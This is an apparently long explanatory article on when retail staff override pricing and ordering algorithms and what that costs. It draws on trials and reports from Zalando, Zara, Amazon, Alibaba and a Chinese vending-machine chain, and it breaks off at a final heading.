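
| Effect of blocking | Pilot, low-rated overrides only | Larger trial, all overrides | Larger trial, lower-rated half | Larger trial, higher-rated half |
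|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (could be chance) | +11% (could be chance) | −32% |

The 237% figure looks so large mainly because profit was small to begin with. Under the managers' prices, one half of the pilot's products was losing money. The trial also lasted only two weeks, which is a short time in fashion. Sales fell by 65% when Zalando blocked the discounts, and it may have had to sell some of the leftover stock at lower prices later, which would not show up in the trial's results.

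In the larger trial, blocking all overrides had no clear effect on profit, but that average hid a difference between better and worse overrides. Blocking the higher-rated half reduced the company's profit on those products by about a third, while blocking the lower-rated half probably helped a little. The trial's short length is a problem here too, but it would tend to hide the benefits of discounting, so the value of the better overrides may be understated.

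### Why staff may never find out

Planners often don't get the experience they would need to learn when to trust the software. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person starts with a belief about whether the machine is the better judge and updates it after seeing whether the machine was right. But they can see this only if they act. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor overrules it, there is no tissue to examine. If both decide against a biopsy, a tumor that both missed goes unseen.

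A simplified example with invented numbers shows how learning can stall. Suppose a doctor thinks a machine's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 70%, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each time the doctor sees that the machine was right, the odds that its accuracy is 90% are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Each visible mistake multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or a third, and a case without a biopsy leaves them unchanged. After one early mistake, it takes five visible successes to bring the odds back above even. A doctor who now distrusts the machine will reject more of the biopsies it recommends, so those successes will come more slowly.

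De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the supervisor in the full model may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better, or may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Persistent overriding therefore need not come from algorithm aversion, an inherent mistrust of machines, according to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work.

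The model fits decisions about what to stock better than decisions about prices. A buyer who keeps a part against the software's advice finds out whether it sells, but can't find this out about a part the store no longer carries. The supervisor in the model also tries to get each case right and never experiments. A retailer can experiment more easily than a doctor can with patients, by following the software in some stores to see what happens.

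Shop staff can similarly overlook sales lost when a product runs out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes an upmarket European chain whose staff reviewed proposed orders for packaged meat and ready meals. They normally cut 15% of proposals, but cut 21% when the product had run out during the previous week. After allowing for other influences, the estimated effect of the stockout was about 2 percentage points. Suppose a shop sells its last 30 ready meals by mid-afternoon. The software may estimate that it could have sold 45, while the person placing the order sees sales of 30 and thinks the proposal is too high. Cuts made soon after a stockout had an estimated 37% chance of leading to another stockout, compared with 15% for other cuts.

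### Losing bad overrides and losing good ones

The financial effect of a fall in a company's override rate depends on which overrides its planners stop making. Suppose they make 1,000 overrides a year, of which 950 lose $10 each and 50 gain $150 each. Banning all overrides would leave the company $2,000 better off, and stopping only the bad ones would leave it $9,500 better off. If the planners stopped making only the 50 good ones, the company would be $7,500 worse off, even though they made only 5% fewer overrides.

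Some companies could get much of the larger gain by filtering overrides. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* uses later data from the same supermarket chain to simulate and compare three rules for blocking cuts to orders. Staff had made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to stockouts.

| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Stockouts avoided | Extra profit | Extra cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
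| Made within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | 1.05% | 1.02% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | 1.34% | 3.58% |
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 0.60% | 4.10% |

The two percentages have different bases, and 1% of profit was worth about four times as much as 1% of holding costs. Blocking the cuts made after a stockout would therefore have brought in about four times what it cost, while leaving 85% of cuts alone. Blocking small cuts, an approach that might follow from the research on forecasts, would have lost money. These results are calculations, and the chain did not test the rules in its stores.

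Zalando's rating could also serve as a filter, but it depends on the company's own forecasts, a weakness that the average results don't show. If a manager knows something important that those forecasts leave out, the override may get a poor rating for that reason, and the filter would block it.

A company could also choose which planners may override, instead of which cases they may override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. If planners differ as much, a company might do best to let a few of them override freely, provided it can identify them.

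It is less clear which overrides disappear when people simply start to trust the software more. At the car-parts retailer in FM magazine, managers were somewhat more likely to override for new products and those with volatile demand, where their judgement was more valuable. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a talk about a field experiment on store ordering, reports that store managers instead relied on themselves when the task was easy. They followed the software most when demand was hard to forecast and its recommendations were least precise, a pattern that would remove good overrides and keep bad ones.

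Even a well-designed trial can miss the overrides that matter most. Suppose a planner's override prevents a $1 million loss once every ten years, an average benefit of $100,000 a year. A 12-month trial would have roughly a 10% chance of including one of these overrides, and a 13-day trial would have less than a 0.5% chance.

The trials also tested people who were still using their skills. Zalando's category managers kept proposing prices throughout, unaware that the company was blocking some of their proposals. If a company banned overrides for several years and its planners' skills eroded, a later trial might find that overrides were worth little, even if they had been valuable before the ban.

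## Zara and Amazon: two ways in which overrides fell

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, and Amazon both introduced software that could do part of their planners' work, and both wanted planners to override it less. Zara still let its managers override the software, but tried to persuade them to follow it by changing what they saw on the screen. Amazon made the software's decision the default and required people to justify overriding it. Researchers measured a moderate fall in overriding at Zara. Overriding apparently fell much further at Amazon, but the evidence for this comes mostly from interviews and company statements.

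### Zara's clearance prices

Zara holds a clearance sale at the end of each season, usually for 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country, supported by a small committee, decides each week which prices to cut. Prices can't go back up, and similar products that had the same regular price must be sold at the same clearance price. If a manager cuts the €19.95 tops to €14.95, they must share a price with the tops already at €14.95 until the sale ends.

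Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe the rule of thumb that Zara's managers used before the company adopted pricing software in 2008. The managers cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the clearance period, or if merging two sets of products would leave them with fewer prices to set. The software instead forecast demand and looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some stock was left over.

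The software and the rule of thumb can give different answers. In an invented example, a ten-week clearance in one country starts with 300 coats that were priced at €100 during the season.

| | Price stays at €50 | Price cut to €30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coats sold per week | 20 | 30 |
| Time until the coats run out | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Share of stock sold by the end | 67% | 100% |
| Revenue | €10,000 | €9,000 |
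| Revenue as a share of the stock's regular value | 33% | 30% |

A manager following the rule of thumb would cut the price, because at 20 sales a week the coats would last five weeks too long. Keeping the price at €50 would bring in €1,000 more but leave 100 coats unsold, and Zara's managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended it country by country until 2012. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the software but could override any price it recommended, while franchise companies could set prices as they liked. The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

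They often didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had data on seven clearance campaigns between the winters of 2010 and 2013, with 374,366 pricing decisions in 56 countries at first and 84 by the end. In the first of those campaigns, managers responded to the recommended prices as follows:

| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
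| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Zara's managers often cut a price when the software advised leaving it alone. They weren't unusually stubborn, since Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding their stock software more than 80% of the time after a year.

### Too much stock and too many prices

Managers overrode more often when they had a lot of stock left. Each extra week that a product's stock would last was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of an override, both in countries with company-owned stores and in franchises. One would expect this if managers were still using the old rule. The new screen may have encouraged them to do so, since it copied the old weekly reports and still displayed stock and sales speed prominently. Revenue is also harder to picture than unsold stock.

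In countries where Zara runs its own stores, managers were 2.6 points more likely to override the software for each additional price in a product group. They also tended to merge more prices than the software advised, which left them with fewer prices to set the following week. In franchise countries, managers were 1.5 points less likely to override for each additional price, although the evidence for this is weaker. They seem to have left some of the extra work to the software.

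One possible reason is that the own-store managers, who all set their prices alongside colleagues at Zara's headquarters in Spain, wanted to prove themselves when the work got harder. Franchise managers worked separately, so they had no colleagues around them to impress. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that busy people will always defer to a machine. The production planners Fransoo and Wiers studied, like Zara's own-store managers, disregarded the software more when the problem was complex.

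The study doesn't show which overrides were mistakes, because it doesn't compare what each override earned with what the recommended price would have earned. It treats the software's prices as revenue-maximizing, which the pilot supports on average. Zalando's managers also cut prices further than their algorithm advised, and the company lost profit when it blocked the better half of those cuts. Some of the Zara managers' cuts may have been worth making too.

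### Two changes to the screen

In the summer of 2011 Zara began showing managers a revenue score, the clearance revenue so far divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. In the coat example, the score is 33 if the price stays at €50 and 30 if the manager cuts it, even though the cut sells a larger share of the stock. The new score matched the software's objective, but it had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software's recommendations.

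A year later, Zara also began showing managers their own scores from the same week of the previous year. A score of 33 is hard to interpret alone, but a manager who sees that last year's was 36 can tell that something is going worse. After this change, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 46.4%.

That figure is the change among franchises minus the change in own-store countries over the same period. If adherence had risen by 11.5 points in franchises and by 2 in own-store countries, for example, the estimate would be 9.5. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in the economy, but not of anything that happened only to franchises in 2012. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so no group kept the old one. Own-store managers had also helped to improve the screen and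 may have responded to the changes, in which case the estimate is too low. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary.

The researchers considered whether the new screen had worked only by reminding franchises that the tool existed. They rejected this explanation because the first change should then have worked too, which seems reasonable. It is less clear why the second change worked. Managers can tell from last year's score whether they are doing better than before, but not whether they would have earned more by following the software.

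Adherence changed most among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. It rose by about 15 points in the lowest quarter of managers and fell by nearly 5 in the highest. Part of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because people with an unusually low or high figure one year tend to be closer to the average the next.

After both changes, average adherence was still below 70%, so managers were overriding more than three prices in ten. The revenue score improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but clearance revenue also depends on how well each season's clothes have sold, so higher adherence may not be the cause. Zara raised adherence without major changes to how the software calculated prices, so better software is unlikely to explain the fall in overrides.

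### How Amazon automated its buying

Vendor managers at Amazon used to work out how much of a product such as detergent each warehouse needed, when it should arrive and what Amazon would pay, then negotiate with the brand and place the orders. In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Staff called the resulting effort Project Yoda, joking that Amazon would use the Force instead of vendor managers. This account comes from the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, excerpted in TheWrap as *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*.

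Ralf Herbrich, who joined as director of machine learning that November, told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products. Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had achieved.

Such a test can't show how much more of a sold-out product customers would have bought, but Amazon also ran randomised trials, which largely avoid this problem. Deepak Bhatia, the vice president for supply chain software, describes them in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*. For several months, algorithms managed some products in the media categories while staff managed others in the traditional way. Staff could override the algorithms but did so "only a small percentage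 of the time". Amazon extended the approach to groceries and other categories. The article gives neither the percentage nor the financial results.

Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them into the tools that vendor managers used every day. At that stage the forecasts were advice, like Zara's recommended prices, and vendor managers still decided what to order.

Bhatia recalls a high-level meeting at Amazon where someone suggested automating some categories completely, and someone else replied that "all hell will break loose". Amazon went ahead in about 2014. According to Bhatia, products were in stock more often and costs fell, and switching one category at a time began to seem too cautious. Kantrowitz dates the decisive change to 2015, when Project Yoda became "Hands off the Wheel" and vendor managers were supposed to let the system do the ordering. The dates may differ because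 categories switched at different times.

Orders now went out unless someone stopped them, as with the automatic firming in Microsoft's software. Earlier, when the forecast was only advice, the vendor manager had to place the order.

### Making overrides harder

At first, Amazon's staff could easily override the new system. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming marketing campaign, the manager could use that useful private information to order more than the algorithm proposed. But Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes as the algorithms proved accurate, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times that draws on current and former employees. Anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the push to automate made people reluctant to try.

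Kantrowitz describes two further pressures. Senior managers set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should be entirely "hands off the wheel". In some cases, a vendor manager who wanted to intervene needed approval from a category manager, a senior figure whom Kantrowitz likens to a chief executive.

Requiring managers to justify overrides might help. Suppose writing a justification takes half an hour of a vendor manager's time, worth $30. A manager who expects to gain $10 by adjusting an order will leave the order alone, and the company is better off. Such a rule would probably eliminate much of the tinkering that Fildes and Goodwin saw among forecasters.

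However, the manager can stand to lose much more than the half-hour. Suppose a vendor manager hears about a marketing campaign and thinks a bigger order has a 60% chance of earning an extra $5,000 and a 40% chance of losing $2,000. On average the bigger order is worth 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $2,000 = $2,200, so the company should want it. But if it goes wrong, the manager's name is on the written justification, whereas if the manager does nothing and the product sells out, the order was the software's. A careful employee might well do nothing. A manager who expects to lose the argument also has less reason to check the order, as the cost-of-checking model implies.

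Another drawback of targets for untouched orders is that the number of bad orders varies. If the target is 95%, a manager who handles 1,000 orders a week can change at most 50. That may be enough in March, but if 120 orders need changing in the week before a major holiday, the manager must either miss the target or let 70 bad orders through. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that buyers had spent much of their time deciding what to order for big holidays, and that management was gradually taking this work away too.

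None of this shows that Amazon lost money by discouraging overrides. The numbers in these examples are invented, and the rules would have stopped bad overrides as well as good ones.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the rules caused. Kwon told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model", and staff were glad to give up tedious spreadsheet work, so some of them would have overridden less even without pressure. The workload must have mattered too. Herbrich said that a vendor manager could once handle a few hundred products and now worked with 10,000 to 100,000, although an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only illustrative. Someone who spent a 40-hour week reviewing 50,000 products would have about three seconds for each. Better forecasts, larger workloads and stricter rules came over the same few years, and nobody outside Amazon has the data to separate their effects.

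Amazon doesn't appear to have published an override rate for any year. The accounts agree on the direction of change, but Bloomberg's story and Kantrowitz's book are not fully independent, because Kwon and Neil Ackerman, a former general manager, appear in both. Bhatia and other executives were describing their own success on a company website. Zara's case is much better documented, with a count of every recommendation that managers accepted or changed.

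### Warehouse managers who were told to leave it alone

Amazon restricted overrides in its warehouses before the software was better than the staff. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 on a warehouse near Seattle that used a program, AutoFlow, to decide how many people should work at each station. Warehouse employees had previously done this in spreadsheets, and Amazon built the program by bringing them to Seattle, where software engineers studied and automated their methods. The early version sometimes recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

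In spring 2019, executives told the warehouse's managers to rely on AutoFlow. They could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly expected not to. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, said the message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it. Shobe's team would have done better than the software, which reacted to small changes in demand by moving workers to new stations and back a few hours later. The program improved over time. Amazon also moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona, where employees could watch several sites at once.

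Letting the software's mistakes play out showed the developers what needed fixing, but they could probably have learned much of this with less harm from a trial at some stations or on some days.

Seven years after the program at that warehouse, Amazon was still having trouble getting managers to follow its staffing software. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents and messages about newer tools. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) describes one that rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers between areas. Amazon projected that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year. Managers complained that the tools overreacted to brief lulls, took people away from urgent work and didn't account for differences in workers' abilities.

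Many Amazon warehouse managers found ways around the staffing software. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, Amazon's documents described sites that kept more staff than the software recommended and hid hours by editing time records. When Amazon first tested a version that enforced the recommendations, one manager asked engineers to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers who also feared that understaffing would hurt their area's productivity, which would give them a strong reason to resist.

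The documents described recommendations as necessary but not sufficient, and one stated that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon planned to count a fall in manual interventions as a measure of success. The company said that the story's premise was wrong, that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers remained responsible for staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. Amazon's wider ambition is still fairly clear. *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* (Kamnani), an engineer's profile on Amazon's own site, describes "hands-off-the-wheel" planning as still the goal, now for staffing at more than 100 sorting centers.

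These managers could see the effects of a bad recommendation within hours, on a floor they knew well. A vendor manager with thousands of products was much less likely to notice one, which may be one reason Amazon met less open resistance in its offices.

### What became of the vendor managers

In a second excerpt, published by TheWrap, Kantrowitz writes that the vendor managers who stayed became auditors. They spent less time deciding how many units to buy and more time finding out which of the algorithm's inputs were wrong. Herbrich gave the example of white socks, which should be easy to forecast, but the system had no prediction for them. A review of the inputs found 58,000 color categories in Amazon's data, many of them misspellings or variant names. After Amazon standardized the colors, the forecasts returned to normal.

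Correcting the data this way probably helped far more than overriding sock orders one by one. It also leaves people in this role with some influence over what Amazon buys, much as Fransoo and Wiers had suggested for production planners. But someone has to notice that a forecast for socks looks wrong, and none of these accounts describes how new employees learn to do that without having ordered socks themselves.

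Salal Humair, another Amazon vice president, told Amazon Science that hundreds of people explained the system's decisions to sellers and others who asked, for example, why their stock levels had changed. A single question could take hundreds of hours of work. Some smaller suppliers, including many that Amazon stopped ordering from, had no vendor manager to ask, according to Digiday.

Amazon (2020) stated that the purpose of Hands off the Wheel was to reassign people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. Jeff Wilke, who ran the consumer business, told Kantrowitz that people who had done repetitive tasks were now free to work on inventions. Kantrowitz found some support for this on LinkedIn, where many former vendor managers had become product managers or program managers at Amazon, then the company's fastest-growing types of job. But Amazon's statement summarizes an article by Kantrowitz,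 so it adds little independent evidence.

Some of the same people also give a less favorable account. A former employee whom Kantrowitz calls Tim knew of product categories that had gone from 12 people to three in two years. At a meeting about the automation targets, Tim said that the staff were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, and the presenter eventually conceded that the program would reduce human involvement. Bloomberg's 2018 story describes software replacing highly paid negotiators, and MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, also describes algorithms replacing a shrinking retail team.

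Tim also said that almost everyone they had known in retail now worked as a product or program manager. Both accounts can be true, because vendor managers could keep a job at Amazon while their old role shrank. Automated ordering was only one reason it shrank. By 2015, independent merchants were selling more through Amazon's marketplace than the retail team sold, and at about twice the profit margin, according to Bloomberg's sources. The marketplace needed far fewer people because merchants chose their own stock and prices.

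It is less clear whether the reassigned staff kept their new jobs. Amazon cut more than 27,000 employees in 2022 and 2023, about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier in 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs, and pointed to generative AI's growing role in planning and forecasting. But Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, found it unclear whether AI had caused the October cuts. None of these reports gives the earlier jobs of the people who left, so they don't show how many were former vendor managers.

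## Alibaba and a vending-machine chain: buyers replaced and overrides rationed

Amazon's vendor managers could still change an order if they justified it. Two Chinese companies have tried stricter arrangements. The e-commerce company Alibaba gave algorithms the final decision on orders for some products and left the rest to human buyers. A vending-machine chain tested a limit on how many of the software's proposals a worker could cut.

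### Alibaba's buyers and its algorithms

Alibaba's buyers traditionally received recommended orders from an algorithm and could ignore them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer system in which the algorithm's order is final. Three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba. The fourth, Linwei Xin, was at the University of Chicago, whose Booth business school covers the work in *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Alibaba began testing the algorithms in April 2020 at a Shanghai branch of its supermarket chain, Freshippo. From August 2020 to November 2021, it compared them with human buyers at Tmall Mart, an online store supplied from regional warehouses.

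Liu and colleagues report that stock levels were lower and stockouts less frequent under the algorithms than under the buyers. Ordering more or less of everything would improve one of these measures and worsen the other, so an improvement in both suggests better decisions.

By November 2021 algorithms were ordering more than half of all products, including all the slow-moving ones (Xin's example is a toilet brush). Alibaba's buyers lost all say over those products but had more time for the rest. A buyer had previously managed up to thousands of products, many of which rarely sold, and that number fell by 70%. If a buyer with a 40-hour week went from 3,000 products to 900, the weekly time available for each would rise from 48 seconds to 160. At Amazon, by contrast, automation coincided with far more products per manager.

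Chicago Booth also reports the researchers' estimate that, for goods with sales of $10 million a day, a simpler algorithm could add $19 million a year to profit and a more advanced one $31 million. Those gains are about 0.5% and 0.8% of sales.

### Panic buying

The algorithms also had an advantage during China's COVID-19 lockdowns, when buyers placed much larger orders but their products still sold out more often. According to Xin, this happened because large orders take longer to arrive when every retailer wants more stock. In Xin's example, doubling an order increases the delivery time by 30% and cuts the share of it that the supplier delivers by 20%.

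| | Usual order | Doubled order |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Delivery time | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| Units delivered | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Time out of stock before delivery | none | 1.5 days |
| Sales covered by the delivery | 5 days | 8 days |

The buyer who doubles the order has empty shelves for a day and a half, then too much stock. Suppliers see orders rise much faster than customers' purchases, which economists call the bullwhip effect. The more advanced algorithm treated the supplier as a second player in a game. It learned from past deliveries how the supplier responded to orders of different sizes, so it could allow for the delay.

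Some of the difference may have come from the products. If buyers were managing more of the fast sellers by then, those were probably also the goods that frightened customers stocked up on, and they might have sold out under an algorithm too.

Alibaba still needed buyers to talk to suppliers, who sometimes share inside information and, Xin said, might find it "weird" to have nobody on the other side of a deal. Buyers also kept ordering products with frequent promotions and price changes, because these orders require coordination with marketing. This division of work makes sense if private information is mostly about promotions and popular products. But it also means that no buyer can act on what a supplier reveals about other products, such as toilet brushes.

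### How the software learns to order

Alibaba trained its algorithms by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score better. Training with real stock would be expensive, so the program is trained on past sales. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Alibaba's latest system.

The program replays 90 days of a product's history. On each ordering day, it receives data on warehouse stock, incoming deliveries and about 190 other figures, such as recent sales, forecasts and coming promotions. It then places an order, which arrives some days later in the simulation. Customers buy what they bought in the real record. For days when the product sold out, Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time stock ran out.

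The score depends on the share of days that end with the product out of stock and on turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales. In one version, Alibaba treated one percentage point of the first as worth about two days of the second, which amounts to minimizing

cost = days out of stock (%) + ½ × turnover time (days).

Suppose the program's penalty is the percentage of days a product is out of stock plus half its turnover time in days. The program orders 200 units, and the product is then out of stock on 5% of days with a turnover time of 20 days, so the penalty is 5 + 10 = 15. On another attempt it orders 260, and the figures are 2% and 24 days, so the penalty is 2 + 12 = 14. The program will then lean towards larger orders in similar situations. Alibaba chose a method in which a second network learns to predict an order's eventual penalty, since Monday's order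 may not prevent a stockout until the following week. One test trained on the histories of 50,000 products.

Managers at Alibaba still decide how many extra days of stock to accept for one more percentage point of availability. They set these objectives in the company's operating system, which passes them to the program as weights in its score. Changing a weight can shift a very large number of orders at once, rather than just one as an override does. But it doesn't help someone who has just heard that a particular supplier's factory has closed.

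### Old rules inside new software

Left to itself, a program of this kind can make elementary mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is full. It may also perform well only after long experimentation with its training settings, and at Alibaba one training run took about 24 hours. DeepStock therefore builds in two rules from traditional inventory management. The program chooses a target for total stock instead of an order, and it calculates the target from five figures: recent and longer-term sales, near and more distant forecasts, and a constant. The order is then

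order = target − stock on hand and on its way, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that weekly sales were 100 recently and 80 over the longer term, and that the forecasts are 140 for the near future and 90 further ahead. If the program picks weights of 0.5, 0.2, 1 and 0.3 and a constant of 7, the target is 50 + 16 + 140 + 27 + 7 = 240. The program then orders 90 units if 150 are in stock or on the way, and none if 300 are.

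Xie and colleagues tested the rules on 5,000 products from a later period than the training data. The table shows how much worse the program did without one or both rules.

| Rules built in | Days out of stock, compared with both rules | Turnover time, compared with both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +10.1 points | +6.1 days |
| Target for total stock only | +6.0 points | +6.5 days |
| Target based on demand figures only | +4.4 points | −0.4 days |

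The third row's label could mislead, because in that row the program uses the five figures to set the order directly. The rules mattered much less with a different training method, which Amazon has used. Without rules, that method's share of out-of-stock days was only 2.1 percentage points higher than DeepStock's, and it held slightly less stock.

The rules make sensible orders easier for the program to learn, but they don't prevent foolish ones. Xie and colleagues point out that the program could in principle learn to undo the rules, for example by raising its target whenever the warehouse is full. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, therefore overstates the rules' effect when it writes that they forced the AI to respect basic inventory logic.

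*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DeepStock as a policy that operators can read, which is true of the last step. A buyer can see that the program ordered 90 units because its target was 240 and it already had 150, and can ask whether 240 is reasonable. But the weights come from a network that can have billions of parameters, and the buyer can't see why the network produced them.

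### From a pilot to every product

Alibaba introduced DeepStock in stages. In July 2024 it tried the system on 10% of its imported products. Their turnover time fell by 9.5 days and their stockout rate by 0.83% compared with the other 90%. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some would probably have improved anyway.

In April 2025 the company extended DeepStock to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. It then simulated what the previous algorithms would have ordered that month. DeepStock's turnover time was about one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no noticeable difference in stockouts. Alibaba estimated the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan out of 5 billion, or 7%, which saves about 13.3 million yuan (over $1.8 million) a year in the cost of capital. By October 2025 DeepStock was ordering everything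 that Alibaba itself sold on Tmall, more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses.

These comparisons were between DeepStock and the older algorithms it replaced, so they can't show whether it orders better than a human buyer would. They do suggest that Alibaba's earlier division of work didn't last. In 2021 buyers were supposed to concentrate on the best-sellers, but the 2025 system covers those too, and the domestic best-sellers had the largest improvement, about four days. Xie and colleagues give no override rate, so buyers may still step in despite the system's full coverage.

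DeepStock may also be less suited to a lockdown than the algorithm that did well in 2020 and 2021. Its training simulation assumes a fixed delivery time for each product, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it could run short of stock if delivery times varied widely. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which will usually contain no crisis. It has handled ordinary delays, but nobody has reported how it handles extreme ones.

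### Two cuts per machine

The vending-machine chain leaves people some power over individual orders. KrASIA's *Smart vending cabinets bring a fresh face to retail in China* describes the machines as cabinets about the size of a freezer. Customers scan a code, open the door and take what they want, and cameras determine the charge. Algorithms determine what to restock, which delivery staff used to decide on the spot.

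Staff may still have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, Chong reports that managers in a Chinese convenience-store chain departed from recommended orders because of heatwaves, and that stores in business districts had to allow for corporate events. A worker who refills a cabinet might hear that half the office will be away next week.

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a retailer with more than 59,000 vending machines and 4,000 products. Some workers could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the proposed quantity for at most two products per machine.

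| Override rights | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline |
| Unlimited | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two cuts per machine | −1.28% | no harm found |

The workers whose overrides were capped achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without the loss of sales. The benefits were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products in their growth stage. The last result matches the car-parts trials, where buyers' judgement helped most with new products.

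The researchers posted the paper in July 2026, but Zhao's CV lists a talk about the experiment in October 2024, so the software tested is at least two years old. Coauthor Tao Zhu shares a name with the chief operating officer of Feng'E Zushi, the vending company that KrASIA profiled. That company is probably the retailer in the trial. If so, it helped evaluate its own policy.

The cap is clearly better than unlimited overrides but only slightly better than a ban. Suppose a machine holds $300 of stock, which costs 20% of its value a year to hold, and sells $2,000 of goods a year, half of which is gross profit. Compared with a ban, unlimited overrides would save $1.17 a year in holding costs but lose $11.90 in gross profit. The cap would save 77 cents, and an undetected 0.08% fall in sales would cancel that gain. Less stock may also mean less expired food, which could make the true saving several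 times larger.

### Why a limit can improve the choice

People may be poor at recognizing when they know something useful. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and give their own the same weight whether or not they have valuable information. Suppose the software proposes 20 bottles of tea, and a worker who would have guessed 10 always gives that guess a weight of 40%. The worker will order 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 bottles, which is probably too few if the guess was a hunch, and too many if the worker knew that half the office would be away.

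A worker who can cut only two of eight quantities that look too high has to choose the two that are most clearly wrong, and knowing that an office will be half empty is a better reason to cut than a hunch. Zhao and colleagues found that capped workers did choose better products to override. They estimated the effect of the overrides themselves, separately from the effect of being allowed to make them. For example, if permission lowers total sales by 1.19% and workers use it on 20% of products (an invented figure), sales of those products must have fallen by about 1.19 ÷ 0.20 = 6%.

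The cap will fail if workers rank products by something other than the retailer's interest. A worker who has to carry the goods might use both cuts on the heaviest drinks. The better results for high-incentive products suggest that pay matters.

Pokharel, Das and Flowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse a harder version of the problem, in which cases arrive one at a time and a person has a fixed number of overrides for all of them. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the expected value of saving the override. Suppose one override and two cases remain, and the next case is equally likely to offer a gain of $20 or $40. Saving the override is worth $30 on average, so the person should use it now on a $40 case but not on a $20 one. If the next case instead offers $10 with 90% probability and $210 with 10%, the average is still $30, but only one case in ten is worth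 an override. People should therefore be most willing to save overrides where most gain little and a few prevent disasters.

Pokharel and colleagues also studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where departures from the usual decisions varied with the day of the week and with openings in scarce housing. That fits rationing, but the researchers had to reconstruct the usual decisions from past records, and a busy Monday could produce a similar pattern without any strategy.

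The vending workers' task is easier because they can compare all the products in a machine and don't have to guess what will happen next week. A filter like Zalando's rating depends on the company's own forecasts. A cap also avoids this weakness, because the worker chooses which overrides to keep.

### Does a cap preserve judgement?

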